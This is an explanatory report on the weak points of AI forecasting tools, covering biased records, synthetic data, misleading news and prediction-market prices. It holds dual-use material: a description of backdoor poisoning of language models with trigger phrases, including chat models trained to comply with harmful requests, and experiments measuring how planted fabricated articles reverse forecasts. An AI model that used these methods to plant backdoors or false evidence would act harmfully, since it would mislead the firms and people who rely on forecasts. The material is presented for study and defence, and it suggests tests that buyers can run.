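For example, take two imaginary provinces with 1,000 months of records each, counting each district separately. Suppose that no district has more than one attack a month:

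| | Well-reported province | Poorly reported province |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of an attack in a month | 8% | 12% |
| Share of attacks that observers record | 95% | 33% |
| Recorded attacks in 1,000 months | 76 | 40 |
| Estimated base rate | 7.6% | 4% |

The second province is 50% more dangerous than the first, but a model that learns from these records will rate it about half as dangerous as the first. A company that should hedge any risk above 10% will therefore fail to hedge its risk in the second province.

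A backtest on the same records won't reveal the mistake. Attacks that observers missed are absent from both the training data and the outcomes used to score the forecasts, so attacks forecast at 4% appear to happen 4% of the time. The tool's Brier score is 0.038 against the records but would be 0.112 against what actually happened.

In principle, an analyst can correct the estimate by dividing it by the share of attacks recorded, but nobody knows that share. If it is somewhere between a quarter and a half, the true rate is between 8% and 16%, and the company still doesn't know whether to buy its hedge. If reporting improves and observers start recording twice as many attacks, a model may treat the increase as a rise in violence.

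Some firms and non-profits try to fill the gaps with human sources. According to The Economist, Aldebaran Threat Consultants in Dubai uses a network of them to build databases that some defence ministries plan to feed into their own models. The Soufan Centre, a New York non-profit, tries to get undercover access to the group chats of organisations that advocate violence. These methods may uncover events and sentiments that public sources miss, but they will cover some places and groups better than others.

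Even a complete record of attacks might omit the cause of the next one. Corrado Scognamillo of the UNDP argues that the available data often do not include what triggers a crisis. Growing inequality, for instance, may matter less than a change in how people perceive it. This would help explain why his team finds the models useful during a conflict but unreliable before one starts.

Readers can tell little about the quality of a forecast's data from the form of the forecast. In April 2026 the International Organisation for Migration, a UN body, predicted that drought, floods and fighting would drive 304,362 people in Somalia from their homes within three months. Less than three weeks later, one of its data scientists told The Economist that the forecast might be only a few percent off. That would be impressive, but an error of 3% is about 9,000 people, so a forecast given to the nearest person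 is falsely precise.

### Events with no precedent

Even a complete record may contain nothing like the event a client asks about. Krishan Sharma, who works on model risk at Citi, told Naik that traditional models often stop working after a trade blockade or new sanctions, because such an event "changes the distribution entirely". A model fitted to the years before a blockade may be useless for forecasting the year after it, even if it describes the earlier years accurately.

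AI progress is a well-documented case. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September, an OpenAI model solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. It was only the second Millennium Problem anyone had solved, according to Scientific American. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

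The 5% forecast looks reasonable based only on the history of the prize. Before September, mathematicians had solved one Millennium Problem in about 25 years, which suggests a chance of roughly 4% a year. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, considers even that too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he points out that the problems are much older than the prize, perhaps 100 years old on average. One solution in 700 problem-years would give the six remaining problems a combined chance of about 0.9% a year.

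Both calculations rest on a single success. If the yearly chance is constant, one success in 25 years is compatible with anything from about 0.1% to 20% a year. More importantly, that success came from a human mathematician, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do. A user who sees only "5%" can't tell whether it comes from thousands of similar cases or from one case of a different kind.

Mayland gave more weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. He was nearly right about the timing, but a different company solved it. Mayland gave a 40% chance that AI would solve a problem, or substantially help to, by 2030. The median forecast on the institute's panel was about 20% for both experts and superforecasters. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, according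 to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025).

Whether those forecasts count as mistakes depends on the question's wording. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027, a forecast that will probably score very well even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. The institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann proof. Its president said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If the 5% forecast used similar rules, it may count as correct too, but a company that relied on it to judge how soon AI could do such work would still have been badly misled.

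### One miss and a run of misses

Even if the 5% forecast was a miss, it proves little by itself. If a perfectly calibrated group makes 100 independent forecasts at 5%, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the predicted events will happen, and critics can choose which one to discuss. Low forecasts on this subject had also been right before. On Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023), 87 forecasters put the chance of a solution before July 2025 at about 0.1%, and there was no solution by then.

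A run of misses in the same direction is harder to dismiss. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with what happened, including forecasts that Todd made as a member of the same panel:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
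| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
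| First solution by AI of a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by more. If the six outcomes were independent and each had an even chance of beating its forecast, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time. They aren't independent, though, since a single cause, faster AI progress than people expected, could explain all of them, just as one war explained several of Vico's successes. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss.

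Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. Most correctly expected it to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. In an earlier survey, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their predictions about right.

The recent run of misses is more telling because it continued after forecasters had seen their earlier ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts dispute that there is a problem. Forecasters who had fully adjusted would sometimes overestimate progress. Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. By the week before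 the proof, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The quotation doesn't identify the forecasters or their question, so strict rules about what counts as a solution may again explain part of the late date.

Todd blames two errors for forecasts that underestimated AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often put forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also misread low test scores. These scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model scoring 4% may be much closer to a high score than it looks. Todd corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts since. The same corrections would lead to overestimates if progress slowed down, and they are no reason to distrust a tool's forecasts about elections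 or interest rates.

### AI-generated training data

Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. According to AI Directory, a Financial Times column compares this to photocopying a photocopy until the details blur.

Suppose a model learns from 1,000 real news reports, one of which describes a coup. It then writes 1,000 reports of its own, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of describing a coup, and a second model learns only from those. There is a 37% chance that none of the new reports mentions a coup, in which case the second model never learns about coups and can't pass them on to later models. If coups do survive this round, they may vanish in the next. An event that appears in 100 of the 1,000 reports has practically no chance of disappearing in a single round.

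Rare events therefore disappear first. The second model could still forecast ordinary questions well while greatly underestimating the chance of disasters, and most tests contain too few disasters to reveal this. Real models don't reproduce frequencies as neatly as this example assumes, and they may lose rare events even sooner if training steers them towards typical answers.

The loss depends on the AI-written reports replacing the real ones. If the developer keeps the original 1,000 reports in every round, the coup stays in the training data, although it could become a tiny share as AI-written reports accumulate. Adding new reports from the real world also helps. Where a program can check AI-written material, as Lean checks proofs, a developer can train only on what passes, but no program can check an invented news report about a coup in this way.

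Synthetic data also affects forecasting when language models write the questions. One model wrote the Daily Oracle questions, and another decided which to keep. When Dai and colleagues had people review 60 questions, the second model's decisions to accept or reject them matched the human consensus 85% of the time. The researchers warn that an outdated model's biases could also enter the questions.

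A developer who trains a forecasting model on such questions also trains it on their errors. If 5% of the recorded outcomes are wrong at random, an event that happens 2% of the time will appear to happen 6.8% of the time. These errors make rare events look too likely, while missing records make them look too unlikely, and a user can't tell from the final probability which effect is larger.

### Deliberate poisoning

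Some bad training data is planted deliberately. Developers collect much of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can post documents there in the hope that a model will learn from them. Earlier research assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in a recent experiment.

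*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other groups trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared if their training data included 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

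Souly and colleagues also made an existing model switch from English to German after a trigger, and trained two chat models to comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. In each case, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, so the effects of some poisoning may fade before a product reaches its users.

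The study didn't test forecasts, so it doesn't show that 250 articles could make a model underestimate the risk of war in a particular country. The poisoned documents had no competition because almost no others contained the trigger. Planting a false belief about a real country would probably take more documents, because the model would also learn from a great deal of genuine text about that country. The study's models were also much smaller than today's leading ones. An attacker who wants to change a single forecast may find it easier to plant an article where the tool's search will retrieve it.

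Poisoned forecasts would be unlikely to show up in a model's overall record. The poisoned models in the experiment behaved normally without the trigger. Suppose a forecasting model has learned to play down the risk whenever a question names a certain country, and only two of 500 test questions do. If it gives 5% instead of 30% on both, and both events happen, its average Brier score worsens by less than 0.002, which is too little to notice.

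A buyer can test for this by changing the country's name in a question, keeping the supplied facts the same, and checking whether the forecast changes in a way the facts can't justify. This test would catch only the triggers that the buyer thought to try. Using a second model from another company also offers some protection, unless both companies collected the same poisoned pages.

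## Unreliable news and market prices as live inputs

A forecasting tool searches the web because its training data stops at a fixed date and the deciding fact may be a day old. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, usually within a day of publication. Four of the six got more than 90% right. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it.

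More than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong article or nothing relevant. Once a chatbot had the right article, it usually gave the right answer. But the BBC is easy to find and carefully edited, so this test is weak evidence of what happens when a search returns unreliable material.

Search results also include press releases, social media posts and articles written by AI. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were at least partly AI-generated, usually without disclosure. Invented statistics from consulting reports can also enter a forecast through search results. According to *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), earlier research found that when documents conflict, models rely mainly on each one's relevance to the query and largely ignore who published it.

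Some tools also read prediction-market prices. None of these inputs has to be aimed at a particular forecast to distort it.

### False claims in chatbot answers

NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims circulating online. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), NewsGuard tests each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

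| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) emphasises the rise in the share of false answers from 18% to 35%. But the share of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%, because chatbots had gained web search and stopped refusing. Among the questions they did answer, the share of false answers rose less, from 26% to 35%. The loss of refusals can still create false certainty, because a user may think a false answer settles a question that a refusal would have left open.

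The monthly figures depend heavily on which ten claims NewsGuard picks. The rate of false answers rose by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025, almost as much as it rose over the whole year. By January 2026 it was just above 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain. Euronews (2025) reports rates of 10% for Claude and 40% for ChatGPT in August 2025, but each chatbot gave only 30 answers, so these rates represent three and twelve false answers.

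NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a later test that left out the malicious prompts, which a company would have no reason to send. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false Russian, Chinese and Iranian stories. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and the remaining answers included both muddled responses and complete failures. Chatbots challenged false stories more often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both.

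Some muddled answers contained a useful warning. Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI added that it had found no official confirmation. A forecasting tool that reduces such an answer to a probability could easily lose the warning.

### The Pravda network

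Many of the false stories in NewsGuard's tests come from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It only republishes content, mostly from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, thinks the network is meant to influence chatbots more than human readers. The group calls this "LLM grooming".

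In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, put the figure at 5%. The study tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok with 13 prompts on April 22, 2025, repeating each from Manchester and Bern to collect 416 answers. Of these, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim, although about a third of the other answers that cited one presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

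The researchers criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. They proposed instead that chatbots cite poor sources when good ones don't cover the subject, a gap called a data void. All 34 citations came in reply to narrow prompts, either NewsGuard's or the researchers' own about details that appeared only in Pravda stories.

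The two results are compatible because the tests used different prompts and different sets of chatbots. Thirteen prompts on one day are too few to establish how common the problem is. The failure rate NPR reported, about a quarter, is closer to NewsGuard's figure, though it covers propaganda from three countries and includes muddled answers.

The data-void explanation is more worrying for users of forecasting tools than for ordinary chatbot users. The study argues that people rarely ask very specific questions about poorly covered subjects, but forecasting tools do so routinely when they search for each of their sub-questions. If a client asks about a border conflict, the tool might search for arms deliveries to one militia, and a propaganda site may be the only source that mentions them. The risk to the client is the same whether or not the network filled that gap on purpose.

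The network's articles may also reach models through their training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that this will almost certainly skew models' future answers, but its tests were less conclusive. It got an older Meta model to reproduce, almost word for word, an article from the Russian state outlet RT that the archive had saved at least 17 times. It could not get the same result for another Russian operation, which had nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab couldn't test the Pravda articles because the Meta model's training data ended in 2023, before most of them existed.

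Blocking known propaganda sites from an AI tool's searches helps, but the tool can still find the same material elsewhere. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that after Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's sites in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

### Errors in ordinary news answers

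Chatbots also make mistakes about news that nobody has tried to falsify. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing sources and sources that didn't support the text.

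For forecasting, the 20% of answers with significant errors of fact or quotation are more relevant than the overall 45% with significant problems. The 20% figure varied little between the four chatbots, from 18% to 22%. Gemini raised the overall figure considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others. The raters worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers, which may have made them stricter.

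The chatbots seemed to be improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The EBU was still citing the 2025 study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The high scores from February 2026 suggest further progress, but multiple-choice questions about single facts are easier than open questions such as why the United States bombed Yemen.

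Chatbots can become much less accurate when a question contains an error. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to questions, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The weakest chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A client who asks "Will Iran reopen the strait by June?" when the strait has never closed could therefore get a confident probability for an event that can't happen.

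### Old reports read as new

Outdated information was among the most common faults in the EBU study. Three chatbots named Francis as the current pope in May 2025, after his death in April. One of them, Copilot, gave the date of his death in the same answer. Copilot also relied on a 2006 BBC article to say that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

A forecasting tool can count an old report twice. Suppose it starts with a 20% chance that Iran will close the Strait of Hormuz, based on a history that includes several empty threats. It then finds an article about one of those threats and mistakes it for a new threat. The 20% already accounts for that threat, so the forecast should not change. If the tool treats the article as evidence that doubles the odds, the forecast rises to 33%.

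A builder can reduce this error by giving the model today's date and making it record both when each event happened and when each article appeared. The publication date alone isn't enough, because a new article may describe an old event.

### Copied reports counted as independent evidence

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, social media users falsely claimed that a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 proved China had secretly sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au carried the story. Flightradar24 confirmed that no plane from Cargolux, the airline in the screenshot, had entered Iranian airspace. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports that six of 11 chatbots repeated the story as fact. Perplexity's account on X said that "multiple credible reports" confirmed it, but those reports appear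 to have relied on the same misread flight data.

Bayes' rule shows how much copied or false reports can distort a forecast. It multiplies the odds of an event by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. A report has a likelihood ratio of 2 if it is twice as likely to appear when the event is coming as when it isn't. If the event starts with a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, one such report raises the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, to give 32 to 4, or 89%. If the five articles are copies of one report, the forecast should still be 33%. If that report is false and has no connection with the event, the forecast should stay at 20%.

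Many real articles fall between these extremes, because reporters share some sources and add some work of their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for reports whose errors follow a normal distribution. If k reports have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reports. For five reports that each double the odds, this gives:

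| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent reports | Forecast, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 44% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% |

Even a modest overlap makes the evidence much weaker than it appears. A tool that treats a correlation of 0.2 as zero will answer 89% when it should answer 63%.

Language models often treat repetition as independent evidence. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* describes a study in which paraphrases of the same point changed a model's answer more readily than the same number of different documents. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 13 models in which exact repetition by one source influenced the models as much as real agreement between several.

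An obvious remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on 2,976 artificial cases, each with two sources that made three reports apiece. Every report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt gave the strength of the correlation between each source's errors, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability exactly.

The instruction made the strongest models worse when a source's reports had independent errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it perfectly, and their average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. Following the instruction produces almost exactly that much error by itself, so their answers without it must have been nearly perfect. With it, they were typically off by about 21 percentage points because they ignored four useful reports out of six. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also got worse on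 independent reports but improved when the reports were exact copies.

The models in this experiment were given the relationships between the reports, but a tool that reads the news has to work them out. Builders can group articles that share wording or quotations, or name the same original source, and show users the number of original sources next to the number of articles. For the cargo plane, this would have shown that many headlines came from one screenshot. But grouping will miss the link between two newspapers that quote the same anonymous official, and it can't show that the original is false. In the cargo plane case, someone had to ask Flightradar24 and check its flight history.

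### Heavy coverage taken for likelihood

A tool can overstate a risk even when every article is accurate and original, because newspapers cover many unlikely events that would matter a great deal if they happened. A hundred articles about a possible closure of the strait show that editors think readers care about it, but not that it is likely.

News coverage is evidence only to the extent that it differs between crises that end in the forecast event and crises that don't. Suppose heavy coverage appears in 90% of crises that lead to a closure and in 60% of those that don't. Heavy coverage then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises a 20% forecast to 27%. If it appears equally often in both, it shouldn't change the forecast.

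Talbot and Olson write that chatbots' answers usually reflect what is most widespread online. Their audit counted false statements and didn't measure probabilities, so it can't show how far heavy coverage moves a forecast. A buyer could test this by asking the tool the same question with five relevant articles and then with fifty that add no new facts.

### Market prices as an input

A prediction-market price combines the views of people who lose money when they are wrong. It is often a very good input, and few AI systems have beaten it. But a model may rely on it almost completely, as GPT-4.5 did on ForecastBench, and any error in the price then carries over into the forecast.

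In a thin market, where few people trade, a small sum can move the price a long way. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the strait closes trades at 20 cents, and offers to sell between 20 and 40 cents total 10,000 contracts. A trader who buys them all at an average of 30 cents spends $3,000. The price is now 40 cents, and a tool that treats it as a probability will double its estimate of the risk although nothing has happened in the Gulf.

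Large markets have had similar problems. The economists David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found that a single trader on the market Intrade placed about a third of all the money bet there on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks before the 2012 US presidential election. The trader lost nearly $4 million, and may have been trying to make Romney's chances look better or may simply have badly misjudged them.

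Other traders have a reason to correct a distorted price, but the correction can take a long time. In a 2025 field experiment, the economists Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, where people trade with play money. The effect on prices had partly faded after 60 days but was still visible. Markets with more traders and more trading were harder to distort. Traders should correct prices faster when real money is at stake, so a distortion probably wouldn't last as long in a busy market on Polymarket.

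An insider who knows about a planned attack and bets on it moves the price towards the truth, which helps any tool that uses the price. But the tool can't distinguish the insider's bet from that of a rich trader with a hunch. Fear of insiders may also drive other traders away, which leaves the market thinner and easier to distort.

AI tools can also misread prices. Vico suspected that Polymarket's price for the closure of the strait reflected traders' disagreement about what counts as a closure. A tool that copied such a price would answer a different question from the one its user asked.

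Even a correct price can lead to double counting. Suppose a report correctly doubles the market's odds, raising the price from 20% to 33%. A tool that starts from the new price and then reads the same report will double the odds again and answer 50%.

A vendor can guard against these errors by showing its forecast with and without the market price, along with the trading volume behind that price. Averaging the price over several days removes short jumps, but it delays the response to real news and does little about a distortion that lasts for weeks.

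### When many users rely on the same feeds

If many firms' AI tools rely on the same news feed, one false story can mislead them all at once. Suppose 20 firms each face a 10% chance that their tool has picked up a false story. On average, two firms are misled, whether or not they share a feed. If their feeds are independent, the chance that at least ten are misled at once is about 1 in 140,000. If all 20 use the same feed, that chance is 10%. If the firms were insurers, all 20 could then withdraw cover from the same shipping route on the same morning.

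The firms would also find it harder to notice the error. A company that checks its forecast against a consultant's may take agreement as confirmation even if both tools retrieved the same article. The danger is smaller if the tools search differently. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots asked about the same events drew on materially different sets of sources, but the cargo-plane story still reached six of the 11 chatbots.

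Market prices can also create a feedback loop. If tools read a distorted price and their users trade on the forecasts, those trades help keep the price distorted, and the tools then use it as new evidence in their next forecasts. The loop breaks only if enough traders form their views without looking at the price. A company that wants an independent second opinion should therefore get one from someone who hasn't seen the price or the articles the first tool used.

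## Fabricated news articles written to move a forecast

The Pravda network's articles don't target any particular forecast, but someone with money or influence at stake could publish a false article for a forecasting tool to find, in order to change its answer to one question. This attacker knows the question but can't see the tool's model, searches or answers, and can influence the tool only by publishing. The article reports an event that never happened and contains no instructions to the model, which infers the forecast from the false report.

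A planted article can mislead a tool even when its model is sound, because the false information arrives with the search results. Poisoned training data, by contrast, changes the model itself before anyone uses it.

### Motives and known cases

Prediction markets give people a reason to tamper with the news. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes death threats from bettors who wanted The Times of Israel to change a report about a missile impact in central Israel. At least one bettor offered a share of the profits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fabian, The Times of Israel's military correspondent, kept the report as it was and went to the police.

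Those bettors wanted to change how the market paid out, not what a tool predicted. But researchers are testing AI systems that settle such markets by reading the news. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) lists planted sources as a weakness it didn't test. All the agents in its designs read the same search results, so one false article could reach them all.

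In August 2026 a fake company called Median Strategies released invented polls on the Los Angeles mayoral race and on elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. According to KERA News' *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026), several media organisations reported the figures as real, and the mayor of Los Angeles shared one of the polls. Many people suspected an attempt to move prediction markets. The 21-year-old behind the polls called them a "short-term social experiment" and denied betting on the races, and Kalshi found no such bets. Polymarket was still checking its overseas platform, where people can trade anonymously. An AI tool that read the resulting stories would have found little in them to show that the polls were fake.

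False reports have also moved financial markets. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes how hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 to announce explosions at the White House. US shares lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) cites a false takeover offer that raised Avon's share price by 20% in 2015 and a fake Walmart press release that raised the price of the cryptocurrency Litecoin by about 30% in 2021.

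There appear to be no publicly reported cases of someone using fabricated news articles to manipulate an AI forecasting tool. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a victim would see what looked like an ordinary forecast with a plausible explanation. The existing evidence about the threat comes from experiments.

### Tests on small models

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested the attack on 500 resolved ForecastBench questions, 15% of which had resolved Yes. The tools searched an archive of 17.4 million news articles but could retrieve only those collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. Filtering by collection date avoids the leaks of later information that spoil many backtests. The researchers added the false articles to their own copy of the archive and did not publish them.

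The tools followed the same steps as Halawi and colleagues' system and took the median of five forecasts. They ran on open models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

The main measure in this research is the reversal rate. This is the share of forecasts that moved to the planted article's side of 50% after the researchers added the article, among those that started on the opposite side. In the basic version of the tool, one false article pointing to Yes reversed 56% of opposing forecasts, five reversed 74%, and ten reversed 89%.

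Those figures include some changes that the false content didn't cause. When the forecasts were rerun with nothing added, 12% crossed to the other side of 50%. Adding any relevant article can also shift a forecast. To measure this, Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles to each question, and 30% of the forecasts below 50% rose above it. The false content therefore accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points. They report no such test with a single balanced article, so the false content accounts for less than the full 56%, but how much less is unknown.

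The attack also worsened the tools' scores. Lu and Zhang built a second version with a prompt that stressed base rates and caution about speculative reports. When five articles pushed each forecast away from its original side, this version's Brier score rose from 0.18 to 0.37 (lower is better), which is worse than answering 50% every time. Balanced articles alone raised it to 0.23, so they account for almost a quarter of the increase.

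One question asked whether Tether, which issues a widely used cryptocurrency, would become insolvent in 2025. The basic tool's forecast went from 15% to 95% after five false articles. Tether stayed solvent, so the Brier score for that question rose from 0.02 to 0.90.

The publisher's name made no difference to the forecasts. Lu and Zhang labelled the same articles as coming from major news agencies, from obscure websites or from the outlets that appeared most often in the archive, and the average forecast moved by 21 or 22 percentage points each time. People who trust a tool partly because it reads reputable newspapers therefore have less reason to trust it.

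The cautious version was slightly easier to mislead than the basic one. It kept at most five articles per question, and only those it rated highly relevant. The false articles were all about the exact question, so they scored an average of 5.8 out of 6 for relevance, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones. As a result, the stricter filter removed mostly real news, and on average 3.7 of the five articles it kept were false.

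These tools forecast poorly even without an attack. Answering 15% every time would have scored 0.13, better than any of them. The basic tool scored 0.16 without news and 0.25 with it, apparently because the model took almost any coverage of an event as a sign that it would happen. If real news misleads a model this easily, false news probably will too, so the study is weak evidence about better tools.

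### Tests on leading systems

Zhang and Stadie, who also studied leaked backtests, tested much stronger models: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20 and GLM-5.3 Flash. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. Each question had an archive of genuine news from the two weeks before the forecast, and they decided in advance which way the false article would push the forecast.

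In the first experiment, each model read five passages before forecasting, with the fabricated article at the top. The article reversed 82% of opposing forecasts on shares and 74% on prediction-market questions. Reversal rates on shares ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. On market questions, all four models tested had rates between 73% and 77%. By subject, the rate was 88% for politics, 83% for economic releases and 51% for sports.

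This evidence is stronger than the first study's because of its controls. A plain re-run reversed 17% of opposing share forecasts, and only 5% of market forecasts reversed when the article never reached the model. The researchers also tested a genuine article in the same top position, this time counting changed decisions in either direction. The genuine article changed 22% of decisions on shares and 17% on market questions, compared with 64% and 52% for the false one. So the presence of a new document explains only about a third of the effect.

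The 82% for shares is probably still a little high for a real attacker, because the researchers used only articles that had already moved a separate model's forecast in the intended direction. This check removed some of the weaker articles.

The second experiment tested whether a tool would find the false article on its own. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading systems from their published descriptions. The Bridgewater system uses ten agents and a supervisor, and xAI's ForecastBench entry averages eight separate runs. Zhang and Stadie added the article to the archive and let both systems search as usual, alongside a simple tool that searched once.

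| Subject | Bridgewater design: found it | Reversed | xAI design: found it | Reversed | Single search: found it | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% | 17% | 33% |
| Sports | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| Politics | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% | 33% | 31% |
| Economic releases | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% | 28% | 30% |

The thorough searching that makes these systems good forecasters also makes them very likely to find a planted article. If each search has a 4% chance of finding it, and ten agents each run six independent searches, there is a 91% chance that at least one agent will find it. Real searches overlap, so this is only a rough estimate.

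The single-search tool's 33% reversal rate on shares is mostly noise. About 20% of its opposing share forecasts reversed even when it hadn't found the article, because many were close to zero and could easily change sign. Averaging makes the larger systems steadier, so more of their reversals are probably due to the article. Political forecasts rarely change sides without the article, so nearly all of the 63% and 74% reversal rates must be due to it.

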